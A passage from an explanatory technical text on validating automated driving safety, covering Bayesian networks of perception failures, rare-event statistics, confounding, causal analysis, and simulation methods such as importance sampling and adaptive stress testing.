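Experts first draw the network. This one had seven nodes and came from an earlier paper, *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023). Weather affects the road surface and the light, which in turn affect reflections. Three nodes point directly to "missed vehicle": reflection, occlusion (something hides part of the vehicle) and truncation (part of the vehicle lies outside the sensor's view).

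A computer then fills in the tables by counting cases in a random 80% of the data. For example, if 200 vehicles were largely hidden but otherwise normal, and the detector missed 30 of them, the table gives a 15% chance of missing such a vehicle.

The remaining 20% of the data serves as a test. For each vehicle in it, the computer looks up the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. A missed vehicle in plain view might get 1%. The computer then calculates how unusual such a low probability is:

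p-value = (training vehicles whose outcome was equally probable or less probable + 1) / (training vehicles + 1).

If 300 of 16,000 training vehicles had outcomes with a probability of 1% or less, the p-value is about 1.9%. Many vehicles share the same probability, so the method also calculates a lower figure that excludes ties. An outcome counts as a surprise if both figures are below 5%, and as a fraction of one if 5% falls between them.

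Next, the computer adds up the surprises in each scene and flags the scene if the total exceeds 5% of the number of vehicles in it. This threshold is low, because one fully surprising vehicle is enough to exceed it in any scene with fewer than 20 vehicles. Experts review each flagged scene and either dismiss it as a random occurrence or propose a condition that the network lacks. They add the condition as a new node, let the computer relearn the tables, and count the flagged scenes again. A lower count means that the new network explains the data better.

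### What the lidar study found

The method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to inspect. The experts examined 62 scenes flagged for missed vehicles and could suggest a new condition in 33 of them.

Those 33 scenes produced 90 suggestions, nearly three per scene. Dense traffic and the size of the vehicle came up 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Eight suggestions were errors in the reference labels rather than conditions on the road.

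The researchers retested three of the suggestions for which they had labels.

| Condition added | Node it might influence | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic density | Missed vehicle | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road | Missed vehicle | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
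| Vehicle activity, such as parked or moving | Missed vehicle | +29.0% | Rejected |

Dense traffic plausibly makes vehicles hide one another. Traffic density also helped explain missed vehicles after the network accounted for occlusion, so the experts drew arrows from it to both occlusion and missed vehicles. They left the role of road type undecided because only 863 of about 200,500 data points were urban.

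Adding traffic density to the network reduced the number of scenes it explains badly by 24.5%. This doesn't mean that dense traffic causes a quarter of the misses. The added complexity alone doesn't explain the drop, because adding vehicle activity, which also has four possible values, raised the count. But the experts proposed traffic density after looking at scenes from the same data set used in the retest, so a new set of drives would be a fairer test.

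Adee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method assumes that rare kinds of scene appear only in the test data, but a random split puts about 80% of them in the training data, where the network learns to treat them as normal. The data had no labels for cars on trailers or for construction, so the researchers couldn't retest those suggestions. Traffic density might stand in for a third variable that they didn't include. Even after many rounds, experts can't show that the network is complete.

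The case study identified a common condition rather than a rare combination. The network can represent combinations because its tables have a row for each one, but the number of rows grows quickly. If occlusion has three values and truncation and reflection have two each, the table for missed vehicles has 12 rows. Adding four levels of traffic density raises that to 48. If the training data contain only five vehicles for some row and the detector found all five, the table gives a zero chance of a miss for that row.

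### Forty events in ten million scenes

A small example shows what such a table can reveal with enough data. A fleet has recorded 10 million scenes and 40 hazardous events. Engineers suspect two conditions, A and B, such as a wet road and a low sun.

| Conditions present | Scenes | Events | Events per million scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2,000 | 12 | 6,000 |
| A alone | 98,000 | 1 | 10.2 |
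| B alone | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Neither | 9,702,000 | 26 | 2.7 |

The rate with both conditions is about 2,240 times the rate with neither. If each condition multiplied the risk separately, scenes with both would have about 19 events per million, or 0.04 events in 2,000 scenes, but the fleet had 12.

One event is very little evidence about A alone or B alone. The 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6, so the rate for A alone could be as high as 57 per million. Even if both rates were at their upper limits, multiplying the two effects would predict only 1.2 events in the scenes with both conditions, so the conditions interact. At the rate for scenes with neither condition, the scenes with A alone would still have had a 23% chance of at least one event, so there is no good evidence that either condition is dangerous alone.

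To an engineer who recorded only A, A would look dangerous, because scenes with A had 13 events in 100,000, or 130 per million, which is 48 times the rate without it. The company might then stop its cars from driving whenever A holds. This would prevent 13 events but give up 100,000 scenes of driving, while stopping only when A and B coincide would prevent 12 events and give up 2,000 scenes.

Neither rule would prevent most of the events, because 26 of the 40 occurred when both conditions were absent. The combination of the two conditions is by far the most dangerous situation in the table, but eliminating it would reduce the total by only 30%.

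The table also requires counts of uneventful scenes, but a fleet doesn't have to store them all. A random 1% sample would contain about 20 of the 2,000 scenes with both conditions, enough to estimate that count to within about 45%. This error is large but hardly matters when the rates differ by a factor of 2,240.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Engineers usually start with more than two candidate conditions. A list of 50 contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Even if none of these combinations had any effect, testing each one at the usual 5% level could flag as many as 61 pairs and 980 triples.

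When events are rare, a single one can make a harmless combination look dangerous. At the fleet's overall rate of 4 events per million scenes, the expected number of events for a pair of conditions that occur together in 2,000 scenes is 0.008. If all 1,225 pairs were equally common, about ten of them would have an event by chance alone. Each of those ten would have a rate of 1 in 2,000, which is 125 times the average. The problem is worse for triples, which are rarer. If each triple occurred in 100 scenes, about eight of them would have an event by chance, and each would look 2,500 times as dangerous as average.

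The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of combinations examined. For all the pairs and triples together, this lowers the threshold to about 1 in 400,000. A pair with two events in 2,000 scenes fails this test, since chance would produce that result about once in 31,000 tries. Three events pass, since chance would produce them about once in 12 million tries, and 12 events pass easily.

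This calculation assumes that the events are independent, which is a more serious weakness for the pair A and B than the number of comparisons. All 12 events might have come from one road on one evening, like Waymo's clusters of lane-closure entries. They would then count as roughly one event, and about ten pairs would have one event each by chance. Before believing the result, engineers should check how many places, days and vehicles the 12 events came from.

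Engineers can also easily underestimate how many comparisons they have made. One weather service defines heavy rain as more than 7.6 mm in an hour and another as more than 10 mm. An engineer who tries two thresholds for every condition has four versions of each pair, or 4,900 pairs in all. An expert watching a recording may also consider and reject dozens of features without writing them down, so a statistical correction cannot account for them.

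New data avoid most of these problems. If the fleet meets A and B together another 500 times and the rate is still 6 in 1,000, it should have about three more events, and the chance of having none is only 5%. If the pair stood out only by chance, there would probably be none.

### Confounding

A pattern can pass all these checks and still be misleading, because a third condition may influence both the suspected cause and the outcome. This is called confounding. The table below gives made-up miss rates for a camera in bright and dim light.

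| Weather | Share of scenes | Missed objects, bright | Missed objects, dim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 80% | 3% | 2% |
| Fog | 20% | 25% | 20% |

The camera misses more objects in bright light than in dim light, in both clear and foggy weather. But suppose that 70% of clear scenes are bright and only 10% of foggy ones are. Across all scenes, the camera then misses 3.8% of objects in bright light and 9.7% in dim light, so brightness appears to help, but only because bright scenes are seldom foggy.

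To remove the effect of the weather, an analyst calculates what would happen if every scene were bright and the weather stayed as it was:

P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ P(miss | bright, weather) × P(weather).

The sum is over the kinds of weather, and "do" means that someone sets a value rather than observing it. The result is 7.4% for bright light and 5.6% for dim light.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show how such a mistake could affect a design. In their example, high luminance is correlated with better detection but makes detection worse. An engineer who trusted the correlation would brighten the images before the detector processed them, expecting fewer misses, but the miss rate would rise slightly, from 5.5% to 5.66%. With the causal estimate, the engineer would instead shift the images towards medium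 brightness, and the rate would fall slightly, to 5.39%.

Confounding is less of a threat when the association is very strong. To fully explain why the event is more frequent in scenes with both A and B than in scenes with neither, a third condition would have to be at least 2,240 times as common in the scenes with both. Night and heavy traffic are too common in all kinds of scenes to meet that threshold, but something nearly unique to the scenes with both, such as a single junction with an odd reflection, could meet it.

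### Causal graphs of dangerous conditions

Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) at the German Aerospace Center apply this reasoning to traffic in general. (Tjark Koopmann is not the Koopman who wrote about heavy tails.) *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* starts from "criticality phenomena", factors associated with higher combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation. Its main example is poor grip, defined as a friction coefficient of 0.4 or less.

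Analysts draw a graph of how the phenomenon arises and how it leads to danger, with arrows from causes to effects. The missing arrows matter most, because by leaving one out the analysts claim that one thing does not directly influence another. They also choose a measure of danger, such as the brake threat number. An algorithm then uses the graph to find an adjustment set, a group of variables that serves the same purpose as the weather in the camera example. With data on those variables, the analysts can estimate causal effects from ordinary driving without an experiment.

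For poor grip, the algorithm found an adjustment set of nine variables, including tyre temperature, tyre pressure, and the car's planned steering and acceleration. A manufacturer can record all nine, but an outsider who treats the system as a black box can't observe the planned values and so can't use this set, however many crash reports are available.

The average causal effect of a condition X on a measure of danger φ is

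E(φ | do(X)) − E(φ | do(not X)),

where E is the expected value. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, estimated this from 900 simulated encounters at a junction. A car with a front camera drove straight on while a cyclist turned left across its path without giving way. The measure was how hard the car needed to brake. Parked cars that blocked the view raised it by 2.01 metres per second squared, or 82%, and low light raised it by 0.85 compared with bright light. Heavy rain had almost no effect, but only because the simulator did not model what rain does. Someone who overlooked this could have concluded that rain was harmless.

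An average effect for one condition can also hide a combination. In the fleet example, the average causal effect of A is about 127 events per million scenes if nothing confounds the data, although A does almost nothing in the 98% of its scenes that lack B. To measure the interaction, the analyst has to compare all four cases:

rate(A and B) − rate(A alone) − rate(B alone) + rate(neither).

This gives about 5,990 per million, so nearly all the extra risk comes from the combination of the two conditions. The same method could show whether low light and parked cars interact at Neurohr's junction, but it would need enough simulated encounters in each of the four cases.

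Once analysts understand a cause, they can write a narrower safety rule. Koopmann and colleagues suggest that a rule might stop a system from operating when precipitation is at least 10 mm per hour and the temperature is at or below 0 °C. Unlike the separate limits in the operational design domain described earlier, this rule excludes only the combination, so the system could still operate on cold dry days and warm wet ones.

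### From triggering conditions to an estimate of risk

In *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving*, Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues instead start from the system's design, before there is much field data, and ask which conditions could make the system fail. They argue that accident records alone can't answer this, because those records show what is dangerous for human drivers. A metal crash barrier, for example, can confuse a radar but not a person.

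Experts go through each function of the system and ask what would happen if its output were wrong in ways described by keywords such as "too late" and "too few". They then build a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the errors and road conditions that could cause it. They use the tree to list each minimal set of conditions that is enough to cause the hazard. In one scenario for a motorway system, fog impairs the lidar, poor light at a tunnel entrance impairs the cameras, and a slower car cuts in from the left, outside the front radar's view.

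Each condition *i* in such a set has an exposure *e*ᵢ, the probability of meeting it in an hour of driving, and an error rate *μ*ᵢ, the probability that it causes the corresponding error. Kramer and colleagues multiply these together for each set, add the products, and multiply the sum by the probability of the basic driving situation. If an error rate is unknown, they set it to 1.

Suppose that the exposures for fog, the tunnel and the slower car are 1%, 2% and 1%, and that the error rates are 10%, 20% and 50%. The exposures multiply to two in a million and the error rates to 1 in 100, which gives one hazard in 50 million hours. If all the error rates were unknown and each was taken as 100%, the figure would be one in 500,000 hours. A company can also work backwards from the hazard rate it could tolerate. If that were one in 100 million hours, the three error rates would have to multiply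 to no more than 1 in 200.

Kramer and colleagues call the result an upper bound, but it is one only if the conditions don't tend to occur together. In the earlier example, ice, low sun and heavy traffic did tend to coincide, so the supposed upper bound would have been a thousand times too low. The method includes a search for common causes, but the formula has no term for them. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists dependencies between triggering conditions as an open challenge.

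The error rates can also depend on each other. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023) found that many of the things that degrade camera data, such as transparent or reflective surfaces, also degrade lidar data.

Gansch and colleagues compared a fault tree with a causal network for an invented system with two sensors. In the fault tree, the conditions were independent, and occlusion ranked third of four by how much it changed the chance of a missed object. In the network, dense traffic could cause occlusion, and occlusion ranked first. But much of its apparent importance came from confounding, because dense traffic also impaired the second sensor. A manufacturer that spent money on seeing past obstacles would therefore gain less than the ranking suggested.

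Putze and colleagues propose a bound that doesn't assume independence. For each known chain of events, they multiply the probability of the trigger by the probability of each later step, given everything before it, and then add up the products. If two chains overlap, the sum counts some cases twice and is too high. In the fleet example, A and B coincide in 0.02% of scenes and lead to an event in 0.6% of those, or 1.2 events per million scenes. If one event in 100 injured someone, this chain would add 1.2 injuries per 100 million scenes.

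The bound covers only chains that someone has identified, so it leaves out the missing mass. Its probabilities also depend on the particular system. A car that uses motorways more will follow more lorries, for instance, and meet more of the ice plates that fall from their roofs. A company therefore can't simply take its exposure figures from human drivers or from another fleet.

### Events and conditions missing from the record

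All of these estimates depend on which events a fleet records. Waymo found its first school bus event through its own monitoring, but a company will find only the kinds of event its monitoring can detect. If the cars save a scene only after hard braking, the record will overrepresent conditions that make them brake hard and miss those in which they fail to brake at all.

The association in the fleet example would remain strong even with a lot of this bias. If the cars recorded every event with A and B but only one in ten of the others, the true rate with neither condition would be about 27 per million, and the rate with both would still be more than 200 times higher. Bias is a bigger problem for weaker associations. If a condition appeared to triple the risk, cameras that were three times as likely to record an event when the condition was present could account for the whole effect.

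A record that contains only crashes can create an association that doesn't exist on the road. If fog and worn tyres each cause crashes but occur independently, crashes without fog will involve worn tyres more often than crashes in fog do, because something other than fog had to cause them. An analyst using this record might conclude that fog and worn tyres tend not to occur together.

Field data can be missing conditions as well as events. A and B might be dangerous only when a third condition, C, is also present. With C in a tenth of the scenes that have both A and B, the failure rate with all three would be 6%. If nobody recorded C, the data would still show 12 events in 2,000 scenes, a rate of 0.6%. But if the fleet moved to a city where C was present in half of the scenes with A and B, the rate would rise to 3%, and the data would not show why.

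Experts who inspect the data can find some conditions that have no label. In the lidar study, they noticed cars on trailers, which an algorithm that searched only the labels couldn't have found. But they could notice only what the recordings showed, and a lidar image might show no trace of a remote assistant's wrong answer, an underinflated tyre or a recent software change.

### Recreating the combination

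The best way to check a suspected combination of conditions, A and B, is to produce it deliberately, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the system fails. Because the engineers decide when A and B are present, a hidden common cause can't link them to the failures. The engineers also don't have to wait for a rare combination to occur by chance.

If the failure rate with A and B is 0.6%, 500 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The engineers would also run the scenario with A alone and with B alone, and should expect almost no failures in either case. If none of the 500 runs with both conditions fails, the engineers may have been unlucky, but more likely the recreation lacks something that was present on the road, such as C. They should then look for it in the original 12 recordings.

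Where engineers can do this depends on the conditions. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* measured the effects of several sensor problems under controlled laboratory conditions. A simulator can run 500 encounters quickly, but the results are useful only if it models the relevant physics, and Neurohr's simulator did not do so for rain. Koopmann and colleagues point out that results from a test track or simulator don't automatically apply to real traffic, because the causes at work may differ. But engineers can't put black ice on a public road to test its effects.

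Manufacturers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. The safety framework for BMW's first level 3 system used designed experiments, field data and expert knowledge (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). Field data can help identify conditions that may be hazardous and show how often vehicles encounter them, and experiments can then measure how the system responds to those conditions.

Checking a repair takes more runs than confirming the problem. If the repaired system completes 500 runs with A and B without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6% by the rule of three, the same as the original rate. To show that the repair cut the rate at least tenfold, the engineers would need about 5,000 runs without a failure.

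## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Engineers can recreate a dangerous combination of conditions only after someone suspects it. In simulation, they can also search for failures that nobody suspects and estimate how often those failures would happen on the road. Simulated crashes hurt no one, and engineers can make dangerous situations as common as they like in the simulation.

### What plain random simulation costs

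In Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws the traffic and other conditions at random, in the proportions expected on the road, and counts the runs that end in failure. If the true chance of failure per run is *p*, then *N* runs give an estimate with a relative standard error of about

√((1 − *p*)/(*Np*)).

Estimating a failure probability *p* to within a relative error of ε takes roughly 1/(*p*ε²) simulation runs, according to *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018). Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%. A 95% chance of being within 10% takes 384 million runs.

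At one minute per run, 1,000 computers would finish 100 million runs in ten weeks. For a failure probability of one in a billion, they would need 190 years. Engineers would also have to start again with each software release. Showing only that the probability is below one in a million takes fewer runs, 3 million by the rule of three, provided the system fails in none of them.

### Importance sampling

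Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a simulated course of events *x* on the road, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. Each failure counts with a weight of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so the estimate from *n* runs is

(1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I* is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't.

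In the earlier example, ice, low sun and heavy traffic are each present 1% of the time, independently of one another. When all three coincide, the system fails in one minute out of ten, so the combination causes one failure in ten million minutes. If engineers simulate 10,000 separate minutes and give each condition a 50% chance instead of 1%, all three coincide in about 1,250 runs, and about 125 of those end in failure. Each of these failures has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. The estimated failure rate is therefore 125 × 0.000008/10,000, or one in ten million, which matches the true rate. The estimate has a standard error of about 9%, and plain simulation would need about 1.3 billion runs to match that.

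This works so well because the engineers in the example already know which conditions to favour. In practice, a program has to learn them from the simulations. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous (the worst 1%, for example), shifts the sampling towards runs like those, and repeats.

One study tested two driving systems based on neural networks, one using mainly lidar and the other a camera as well. Each system drove a car among five other vehicles on a simulated 2 km stretch of a Californian motorway. Networks trained on recordings of real traffic controlled the other vehicles, and about 500 numbers described each run. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a chosen threshold. Under learned sampling, the other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. This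 produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

The gain in precision was sometimes small. At the strictest threshold for the lidar system, 100,000 runs with learned sampling gave an estimate of 19.8 events per million runs, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain runs gave 20, with a standard error of 14.1. This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used for learning (100 rounds of 5,000). Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of less than 6. Learning took far fewer runs for the camera system, at 20,000 (20 rounds of 1,000). The method also helps more when events are rarer.

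### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why better algorithms did not quickly solve the problem. Driving simulations have many variables, and the events that matter are rare. Liu and Feng argue that each difficulty interferes with the usual remedy for the other.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often rare failures occur, but it can become unreliable when there are many variables. Each run's weight is a product with one factor for every random choice the engineers have altered, such as each vehicle's movement at each moment. Suppose each factor averages 1 and has a variance of only 0.01. After 500 independent choices, the average squared weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. A few runs then dominate the estimate, and 10,000 runs give only about as much precision as 70 equally weighted ones. After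 1,000 choices, they give less precision than a single equally weighted run. Liu and Feng say this problem is why most earlier tests of this kind covered only short scenes with few vehicles.

Deep learning can handle many variables, but it needs informative examples. A network learns by computing a change to its parameters from each run and averaging these changes over many runs. If only one run in a million contains information about crashes, the others add only noise to the average. Liu and Feng prove that leaving out the uninformative runs does not change the expected result. Leaving them out also reduces the variance at least a millionfold if the changes computed from uninformative runs are typically as large as those from informative ones.

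The theorem is useful only if you can tell which runs are informative, and Liu and Feng acknowledge that this is difficult. The informative runs include near misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn from both.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a testing method on this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward, to train a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The reward favoured choices that made the crash estimate more precise. They trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible within a short time, skipping more than 99% of the time steps. All other vehicles, and the chosen vehicle at other moments,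 drove as people normally do, so this driving did not change the run's weight.

The researchers counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Plain tests needed | Tests needed with the method | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
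| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The first row has the best support because the researchers also ran 234 million plain simulations of that road, and the two methods agreed on a crash rate of about one in 6 million tests. In the altered traffic, the car crashed in about one test in 300, roughly 20,000 times as often, so the estimated crash rate depends heavily on the weights. The same trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining, so a company might not have to retrain it for each release.

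In the track tests, a real car reacted to simulated vehicles while running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Nobody could run 25 million track tests to check the result, so these two speed-ups are calculated figures. An estimate from 117 tests also can't account for any kind of failure that didn't occur in them.

### Reaching one in a million in six steps

Subset simulation replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. Engineers choose a measure of danger, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, and a series of increasingly strict levels. The chance of a failure is then

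P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given level 5).

If each of the six factors is one in ten, the product is one in a million.

Suppose engineers start with 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these 100 becomes level 1. They then make small random changes to the 100 runs, such as a slightly earlier lane change, until they have 1,000 runs with gaps no larger than level 1. They accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the runs in the proportions the traffic model implies. They keep the 100 new runs with the smallest gaps and repeat the process.

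Six levels take about 5,500 runs. If all the runs within a level were independent, the standard error would be about 23%. The real error is larger because runs that descend from the same parent resemble each other. Plain simulation would need about 18 million runs to reach a standard error of 23%, and 5,500 plain runs would have only a 0.5% chance of including even one failure.

Like extreme value theory, the method needs a measure that gets worse gradually as a failure approaches. It could help engineers find the case of the slow car on the curve, but probably not the case of the pale lorry that the automated car fails to see at all.

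A large number of variables is an obstacle here too. Engineers who change hundreds of variables at once have to reject most of the new runs, but if they change only a few, the new runs stay close to the old ones. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) discussed 17 research papers with 21 practitioners at a large carmaker. One paper used a form of subset simulation to find rare failures in car-following. The practitioners said they already used similar methods, and that the key limitation was scenario spaces with many variables.

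### The likeliest path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents it with a test of an aircraft collision avoidance system. At each step of the simulation, chance decides things like the next sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. A learning program makes these choices instead and tries to maximise

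Σ log P(choice at step *k*, given the situation at step *k*)

over all sequences that end in a failure. An unlikely choice costs a lot, so the program prefers a run of slightly unlucky events to a freak one. For example, ten sensor errors in a row that each have a probability of 0.2 have a joint probability of one in ten million. That path beats a single freak error with a probability of one in a billion.

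The search can treat both the driving system and the simulator as black boxes. One version needs access only to the simulator's random number generator. Another looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which is useful for comparing a new software release with the old one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to cars and reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the earlier search algorithm, and used less computation.

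Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the basic method tends to find crashes no driver could have avoided, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out a metre ahead, and to find the same type of crash repeatedly. They got a more varied and useful set of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

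Until recently, researchers had demonstrated such methods almost entirely on simple academic driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to the software of a commercial self-driving lorry. One was adaptive stress testing. The other trained a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce a varied set of failures. Both found simulated collisions when vehicles merged or cut in, where plain simulation found none. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort the failures into common types and identify the moments that most influenced the outcome, because engineers can't work out what to repair from a list of hundreds of crashes alone.

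### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

The most likely path to failure can be far less probable than failure itself. Suppose that this path has a probability of one in ten million, and that 10,000 other paths to failure each have a probability of one in a hundred million. The total probability of failure is then about 1,000 times the probability of the most likely path.

The share of a search's test runs that fail measures how efficiently the search finds failures, not how often the system would fail on the road. Naziri and Stocco report that their guided search had a failure rate 187% higher than random testing for one learned driving model and 37% higher for another. A driving system could fail in half of all guided tests and still be very safe if the situations in those tests almost never occur. O'Kelly and colleagues criticise searching for "any crash" because engineers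 need to know how likely each failure is to decide which to fix first.

Most research is nevertheless about finding failures. Of the 17 papers that Song and colleagues selected from about 1,400, 16 described ways to generate dangerous scenarios. Only one dealt with how to argue that testing is complete, although the practitioners had rated that question 4.4 out of 5, tied for the highest of 12.

A search can still help engineers estimate how often failures will happen. Once it has revealed a trigger, they can separately measure how often vehicles encounter it and how often the system fails when they do, as with the lorries standing across the road.

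### An independent test of Autoware

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a test that outsiders could run on any driving system as a black box. The test checks basic skills in set scenarios, then uses importance sampling in continuous traffic to estimate a crash rate and look for unknown failures. *Part II* (2026) applied it to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test town.

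Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skill tests, each of which required it to avoid every collision. In about 3,500 laps through simulated traffic, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator, had put Autoware's rate at 4.16 per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The use of a higher crash rate for human drivers accounts for more of the drop in this ratio than Autoware's lower rate does.

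The traffic also exposed a fault that a list of scenarios would probably have missed. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck, but only if the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

The test is good evidence that outsiders can find such faults without seeing inside the system, but weaker evidence that the method is fast, because Autoware's crashes aren't rare. At one crash per 330 miles, estimating the crash rate to within 10% would take about 33,000 miles of plain simulation. For a system as safe as a human driver, it would take about 33 million miles.

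### When the search misses a failure region

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is much too low. In the example with ice, low sun and heavy traffic, the system also fails about once in a million minutes in ordinary conditions, so its total failure rate is about 1.13 per million. Suppose the engineers estimate this total from the same 10,000 runs. There is a 98% chance that none of the runs contains an ordinary failure. In that case, the engineers see only the 125 or so failures with all three conditions, and they report a rate of 0.1 per million, about an eleventh of the true rate, with a standard error of 9%.

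The estimate is still unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. About once in 800 repetitions, a failure would occur in a run with none of the three conditions, and its weight would be so large that the estimate would come out almost 700 times too high. Someone who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get the low figure.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that importance sampling can underestimate the probability of failure while reporting a small error whenever failures lie in separate regions and the sampling concentrates on one of them. In a test with two variables and two important failure regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, while its reported error was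 mostly below 5%. The estimates from a form of subset simulation were 30% to 40% too low. A version of the cross-entropy method that could concentrate on two regions at once did well, but its users had to set it up for two.

Feng and colleagues ran into a similar problem. In one version of training, their network learned only from traffic it controlled. The number of crashes during training rose, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that kept exploring.

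Isolated combinations are especially easy to miss. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) had a language model search for the weaknesses of a network that recognised coloured digits. The search did much better when the network's training data lacked a certain digit or colour entirely than when it lacked ten random pairs of digit and colour. The random pairs were harder to find because they followed no pattern, so finding one gave no clue to the other nine.

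The method that Liu and colleagues use makes another vehicle's behaviour more dangerous only at moments when a model of a human driver might crash. If the automated system has a weakness that people don't share, this model may show no risk of a crash at the moments that trigger it. The traffic then stays normal, and although the estimate remains unbiased, the method finds that weakness no faster than plain simulation.

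### A guaranteed upper bound, and its price

Arief and colleagues propose a way to avoid undetected underestimates. It assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a situation leads to failure, so does any situation at least as extreme in every variable. It follows that if the system is safe in one situation, it is also safe in any situation that is milder in every variable.

For example, if a car copes with rain of 5 mm per hour and a certain density of fog, it must also cope with any lighter rain combined with any thinner fog. Each safe run therefore rules out failure in a rectangle of milder conditions. The method treats everything outside these rectangles as a possible failure. This area contains every real failure region, including any that the search never reached, so its probability is an upper bound on the probability of failure.

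Calculating that probability is still a rare-event problem. The edge of the cleared area has many corners, and reliable importance sampling has to concentrate some runs near each corner that matters. The method therefore uses a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, then shifts this boundary until no uncleared situation counts as safe. An optimisation program finds the most likely point in each part of the possible failure area, and the sampling covers all of these points. In the two-variable test, the network reduced the number of points from 64 to 2. The upper bound was always above the true value, even though the method started with samples from the simple search that had found only one region. Without the network, the bound was up to 100 times looser.

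The guarantee also requires that the true distribution of the variables be known and that its extreme values become rare quickly, as in a bell curve. For driving, monotonicity is the hardest assumption to accept. Koopman's example of a system that handles dry and wet roads but misjudges a damp one would violate it, and so does the fault in the roundabout, which depended on a particular position rather than an extreme one. Some conditions, such as the colour of a lorry, have no order from mild to extreme. If the assumption is false, testers would wrongly conclude from a safe run on a wet road that the damp road is also safe, and the "upper bound" may be below the true probability.

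### When the traffic model is wrong

The weights in importance sampling come from a model of how often conditions occur on the road, so any error in that model carries over to the estimate. In the example, if shared causes made ice, low sun and heavy traffic coincide in one minute out of a thousand, the correct weight would be 0.008 instead of 0.000008. The same 10,000 runs would still produce the same 125 failures, so the simulations would not reveal that the engineers had wrongly assumed independence.

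In Liu and colleagues' model, a simulated driver sometimes fails to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the adjustment was meant to produce realistic crash statistics, this agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. It also concerns crashes among human drivers, and O'Kelly and colleagues note that recordings of ordinary traffic don't show how people behave around automated cars.

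If a simulation's driver model makes human errors too rare, it most severely underestimates the rate of crashes that need several errors at once. For example, if simulated drivers run red lights a third as often as real drivers, the simulation underestimates the rate of crashes that depend on one such driver by a factor of three. If a crash needs two independent errors that are both underestimated this much, the factor is nine.

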